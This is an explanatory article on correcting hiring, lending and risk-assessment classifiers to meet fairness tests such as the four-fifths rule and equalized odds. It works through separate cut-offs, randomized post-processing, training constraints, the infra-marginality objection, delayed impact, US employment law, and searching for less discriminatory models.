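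## Correcting a classifier to pass one test, and the cost on the other

A company whose classifier fails one of the tests can move the cut-offs, change some of the decisions or train a different model. When base rates differ between the groups, no classifier better than chance can score a perfect 1.00 on both ratios, so a correction that raises one often lowers the other.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

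Most classifiers score people before sorting them, so a company can raise a group's selection rate by lowering the cut-off for that group, without retraining the model.

Screener 1 shortlists 450 people from group A and 310 from group B, a ratio of 0.69. It needs 360 from group B to reach 0.80. Suppose the company lowers group B's cut-off until 50 more people pass, of whom 20 are qualified and 30 are not.

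| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 450 | 310 | 360 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Selection-rate ratio to group A | – | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Equalized odds ratio | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Both of group B's rates are now higher than group A's, so applicants in group A have a worse chance whether or not they are qualified. The 0.70 alone doesn't show which group has the lower rates.

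The loss depends on how well the score ranks the people just below the old cut-off. If all 50 were qualified, the equalized odds ratio would be 0.83, and if none were, it would be 0.58. Making the selection rates exactly equal would mean selecting 140 more people from group B than Screener 1 did. Only 60 of the people Screener 1 rejected in group B are qualified, so at least 80 of the 140 would be unqualified and the equalized odds ratio could not exceed 0.47.

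*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that separate cut-offs on an accurate score equalize selection rates with the smallest loss to the decision-maker. If the company must take a fixed share of each group, it does best to take the highest scorers in each. The paper also describes an older method, which replaces each score with a percentile within the person's own group. Someone ahead of 90% of group B then gets the same score as someone ahead of 90% of group A, and a single cut-off on the percentiles selects the same share of both groups.

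### Post-processing for equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues proposed a correction for equalized odds that also leaves the trained model unchanged. The company needs labeled past cases to set up the correction, but afterwards needs only each new person's score and group.

The method is easiest to picture using each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis for every possible cut-off. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so high that nobody passes, to the top right, where everybody does. The more accurate the score, the closer the curve comes to the top left.

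Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have the same TPR, which puts them at the same height on the graph. The company can always achieve this with one cut-off per group. Equalized odds requires the groups to be at the same point, and their curves may meet only in the two corners. Hardt and colleagues solve this problem by making some decisions at random. A group gets two cut-offs. People above the higher one always pass, people below the lower one never do, and people in between pass with a fixed probability. By varying the cut-offs and the probability, the company can move a group to any point between its curve and the diagonal that represents pure chance.

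Randomizing decisions can move a group below its ROC curve but not above it. The best point that all the groups can share therefore lies on whichever curve is lowest there, so every group is limited to the error rates of the group that the score predicts worst.

Screener 2 shows what this can mean in practice. Suppose the company has only its yes-or-no decisions, not the scores. Group A has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, while group B has 60% and 28.6%. No coin toss can make group B's decisions as accurate as group A's, so group A has to move. If the company considers both kinds of error equally costly, the best solution leaves group B's decisions unchanged and does two things to group A:

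1. It keeps a random 69% of the people whom Screener 2 shortlisted.
2. It adds a random 24% of the people whom Screener 2 rejected.

Group A then has 300 qualified people on the shortlist instead of 400, and 143 unqualified people instead of 50. The equalized odds ratio rises from 0.35 to 1.00 and the selection-rate ratio from 0.84 to 0.86, so Screener 2 now passes both tests. But no more qualified people from group B reach the shortlist than before. A company with the scores could usually do better, because it would have more combinations of error rates to choose from. Hardt and colleagues recommend the method only when investing in better data is no longer an option.

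A study of credit scores compares how much profit a lender would lose by equalizing odds or selection rates across racial groups. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equalized odds kept 80.2%, and equal selection rates kept 69.8%. With the single cut-off, Black borrowers who would repay had a much harder time getting a loan than others who would repay. Equalizing selection rates reversed that gap.

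### Limits during training

A developer can also apply the limit during training. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, train a model for accuracy while keeping the groups' selection rates within a set tolerance, such as the four-fifths ratio.

Training algorithms improve a model in small steps, but a yes-or-no decision doesn't change until a score crosses the cut-off, so developers replace the decision with something smoother. A common substitute is the covariance between group membership and the raw score, which can be near zero while the selection rates are far apart, because a few extreme scores can offset many moderate ones. Khatti and colleagues instead use a steep S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If every person's value on the curve is within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and the groups' average values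 differ by at most 0.05, the actual selection rates in the training data can differ by at most about 0.07.

Another approach is to correct decisions one at a time. The tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* replaces a candidate's group, and close proxies for it, with the values of the advantaged group. It then scores the candidate again and flags the decision if the result changes. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the selection-rate ratio substantially but did not bring it to parity, because inputs the tool treated as merit were still correlated with group.

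### One correction in eight settings

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Nithin Narla tested how well post-processing works across different settings. He applied one tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, to eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school (twice, on the same data), consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school results. He trained up to three standard types of model in each, which gave 21 combinations of model and setting. He corrected each model twice, in separate runs for equal selection rates and equalized odds. The tool makes some decisions at random, so identical runs gave different results until he fixed the random seed.

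The table shows how equalizing selection rates affected gradient boosting models. In the two lending rows, the model predicts default, so a ratio above 1 means it flags the first group more often.

| Setting | Groups compared | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to pass the bar exam | Minority to majority | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Predicted to default on a consumer loan | Lowest to highest income quarter | 2.78 | 0.97 |
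| Predicted to default on a farm loan | Partnerships to corporations | 0.65 | 1.04 |

If the reported ratios and gaps describe the same corrected model, most of the improvement in the law-school result came from predicting failure for more majority students. The figures imply that the share of majority students predicted to pass fell from about 98% to about 70%, while the minority share rose only from about 63% to 67%.

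The consumer-loan result is worse. Before the correction, the model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual rate of 20%. Low-income borrowers were now flagged about as often as richer ones, but far more often than before.

The loss of accuracy varied widely by model and dataset. In one of the two law-school evaluations, all three models narrowed the selection-rate gap by 96% or 97%, but logistic regression lost 14.8 percentage points of accuracy and gradient boosting lost 15.9, while a random forest lost only 1.0. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on the health data and by at most 3.5 on the criminal-justice and income data.

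The correction widened the gap in selection rates in 3 of the 4 combinations where the gap had been less than 5 points, and narrowed it in 9 of the 14 where it had been more than 20 points. Four of the other five failures disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The fifth was a random forest trained on school results, where the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on those records work badly on new people. When he chose the cut-offs on records that the model had not seen, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

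On the income data, correcting for equalized odds also helped with the 80% rule. The original classifier had selected five racial groups at less than 0.8 times the rate of white respondents, and the correction raised four of them above that level. The ratio for Black respondents went from 0.72 to 0.83.

These before-and-after figures combine the effects of a fairness constraint and a new objective, so the loss of accuracy can't be attributed to the constraint alone. The original models predicted an outcome when its probability exceeded 50%. ThresholdOptimizer chose cut-offs to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases, which in effect moves the cut-off to the average risk. For consumer loans, that means flagging people at about a 20% risk of default, which would explain much of the jump to 40% even without a fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges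 that separating the two effects would have required a run with the new objective and no constraint.

### The objection: one standard for everyone

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and several co-authors object to enforcing either measure. They would estimate each person's chance of the relevant outcome as accurately as possible, then apply one cut-off to everyone.

Suppose finding a qualified applicant is worth 1 to the company and an interview costs *c*. Shortlisting someone whose chance of being qualified is *p* is then worth *p* − *c* on average, so the company should shortlist everyone whose *p* is above *c*, whatever their group. Using different cut-offs for different groups would mean rejecting some applicants while shortlisting others who are less likely to be qualified.

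Such a rule generally fails both tests. Suppose a score accurately divides applicants into people with an 80% chance of being qualified and people with a 20% chance. Group A has 500 of each, and group B has 200 with an 80% chance and 800 with a 20% chance. The company shortlists everyone with an 80% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Qualified people selected (TPR) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
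| Unqualified people selected (FPR) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

The selection-rate ratio is 0.40 and the equalized odds ratio is 0.29, although people with the same chance get the same decision. To raise group B's TPR to 80%, the company would have to shortlist 480 more people from group B who have a 20% chance, while rejecting all 500 people in group A who have the same chance.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a selector holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, just above and below the cut-off. The TPR and FPR also count everyone far from the cut-off, so they differ between the groups whenever the groups' risks are distributed differently.

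The 2017 paper used data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate the loss from equalizing. The table compares each rule with a single cut-off on the predicted risk of violent crime, and every rule detains 30% of the defendants.

| What the rule equalizes | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
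| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| FPR | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cut-off detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Release is the favourable decision, and the release rates of 60% and 82% give a ratio of 0.73. The rule that Corbett-Davies and colleagues find best for public safety would therefore fail the 80% test.

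They argue that equalizing can harm both groups. If 25% is the right level of risk at which to detain someone, equal FPRs would require cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. The lower cut-off would detain white defendants whose risk is below 25%, and the higher one would release high-risk black defendants, whose crimes would fall mostly on black communities. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that formal fairness constraints typically lead to policies that are worse than some alternative on every one of the decision-maker's goals.

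The objection is weaker against the 80% rule than against exact equality. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a single diabetes screening cut-off of 1.5% risk selects 76% of white patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. Equalizing those rates would mean screening some people at lower risk while skipping others at higher risk. But the lowest rate is 0.82 times the highest, so the 80% rule would require no change.

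### Replies to the objection

A single cut-off is only as fair as the risk estimates it uses. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this themselves with a bank that estimates risk from postal districts alone. People with the same score default equally often whatever their race, yet the bank refuses creditworthy Black applicants because of where they live. The score has to use the relevant information, and sometimes that includes group membership. In Broward County, women whom the COMPAS program scored 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. One cut-off on that score would treat women as riskier than they are. Biased labels cause the same problem, because a model trained on them will underestimate some people's chances.

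Hardt and colleagues can reply that equalized odds, unlike a single cut-off, gives the company a reason to improve its score for a badly predicted group. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that unequal error rates need not mean poor information. In their Broward data, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. The predictions were therefore about equally good for both groups, even though the FPRs were far apart. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalize the FPRs by making black defendants' scores less informative, until that chance fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

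The blurring example is a strong argument against checking the FPR alone. It is weaker against equalized odds, because blurring also changes the TPR and lowers the group's ROC curve, which leaves the decision-maker with worse options. The first finding is harder to answer, because if a score already predicts both groups equally well, a gap in error rates gives no reason to collect better data on one group in particular.

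Another reply is that a single cut-off is not neutral. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) points out that a high cut-off treats a mistaken selection as worse than a missed one, which is a value judgment. The paper also denies that reproducing the status quo is neutral. It gives the example of a profiling system that Austria's public employment service defended as objective because it reflected the "harsh realities" of the job market.

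Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that one cut-off does not suit every case. The losses from a decision can differ from person to person, a lender may not have enough money for every good borrower, and a decision about one person can affect others. They mention that separate lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and that a diverse class may benefit all its students. They think a decision-maker should pursue such goals directly, because equalizing error rates may not achieve them.

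The objection is therefore a convincing reason not to force a classifier to reach a given ratio, but the ratios can still be useful to an auditor. The bank that used only postal districts could show that its scores were equally accurate for both races, but the large gap in approvals among people who would have repaid their loans would have prompted someone to look at its inputs.

### What happens to people after selection

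Both ratios describe a single round of decisions. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models what happens afterwards, using a lender whose decisions change borrowers' credit scores. Borrowers gain points if they repay and lose points if they default.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 20 points on average, one with a 70% chance gains 5, and one with a 60% chance loses 10. If the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to make money, it can lower the cut-off for a disadvantaged group to 70% and still help the extra borrowers on average. If it must lower the cut-off to 60% to equalize selection rates, the extra loans near that cut-off reduce borrowers' scores on average. Liu and colleagues showed that requiring equal selection rates or equal TPRs can harm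 a group in this way, even where a lender pursuing only profit would not. Neither requirement always causes harm, and both are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay.

That result corrected an early assumption that a fairness constraint would at least benefit the group that was behind. Later researchers tried to control the effects directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a way to train a model to be as accurate as possible while limiting its measured later effects on people, such as changes in their finances. This method needs records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions, which few companies keep. Others have modelled repeated decisions, including whether people stop using a system that treats them badly. Research on the question continues in work such as *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*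 (2026).

### What US employment law allows

US employers cannot safely use separate cut-offs by race or sex, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars them from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, setting different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", the US Employment Service's practice in the 1980s of converting applicants' aptitude-test scores into percentiles within their own racial group before sending them to employers. Computer scientists later proposed the same calculation as a way to repair disparate impact.

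If Screener 1 counts as an employment-related test, lowering group B's cut-off to add 50 people would break this rule, and so would randomly reversing Screener 2's decisions on group A. Scholars disagree about how far the law restricts algorithms that use group membership. According to Raghavan and Kim, such methods have had limited use in hiring because developers worry about being accused of discrimination.

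*Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters' case, limits what an employer can do after seeing a test's results. The Supreme Court reasoned that the 1991 Act already forbids rescoring a test to change the racial results, and that throwing the test out for that purpose is a larger step. But it said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A company therefore has more freedom while it is still choosing a screener than after applicants have their results.

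### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The main alternative is to look among models of similar accuracy for one with a smaller disparity. Such models differ because changing the inputs, settings or training sample changes how they rank the same people. A company could search as follows:

1. Train many models, none of which receives the applicant's group.
2. Measure each one's accuracy, selection rates, TPR and FPR by group on applicants it was not trained on.
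3. Discard the models that are clearly less accurate than the best one.
4. Choose among the rest by their disparities, and check the choice on fresh data, because the best of many models on one test set may simply have been lucky.

Suppose the search finds a model that uses one cut-off for everyone and shortlists 380 qualified and 45 unqualified people from group A, and 262 qualified and 80 unqualified people from group B.

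| | Selection-rate ratio | Equalized odds ratio | Qualified people shortlisted | Unqualified people shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 640 | 120 |
| Screener 1 with a lower cut-off for group B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 660 | 150 |
| New model | 0.80 | 0.79 | 642 | 125 |

The new model is about as accurate as Screener 1, passes the 80% rule, and worsens equalized odds less than the separate cut-off did. Such a model may not exist for a given job, and the only way to find out is to search for one.

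Developers can automate the search by having the training algorithm optimize for both accuracy and low disparity. The finished model still doesn't take anyone's group as an input, although the developers used that information to choose it. Raghavan and Kim cite evidence that the loss of accuracy may be mild, but these methods were not yet widely used in practice when they wrote. They also warn that developers learn little about the alternatives when an algorithm returns only one model. A developer who compared several models might notice, for example, that one relied heavily on where candidates went to college.

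The search carries some legal risk because the federal government now objects to employers making race-conscious choices to escape disparate-impact claims. Some scholars think that leaving group membership out of the finished model avoids the problem of using a protected characteristic. But if a rejected applicant claims that a less discriminatory alternative existed, a company that kept records of its search can show which alternatives it tried and how well they worked.
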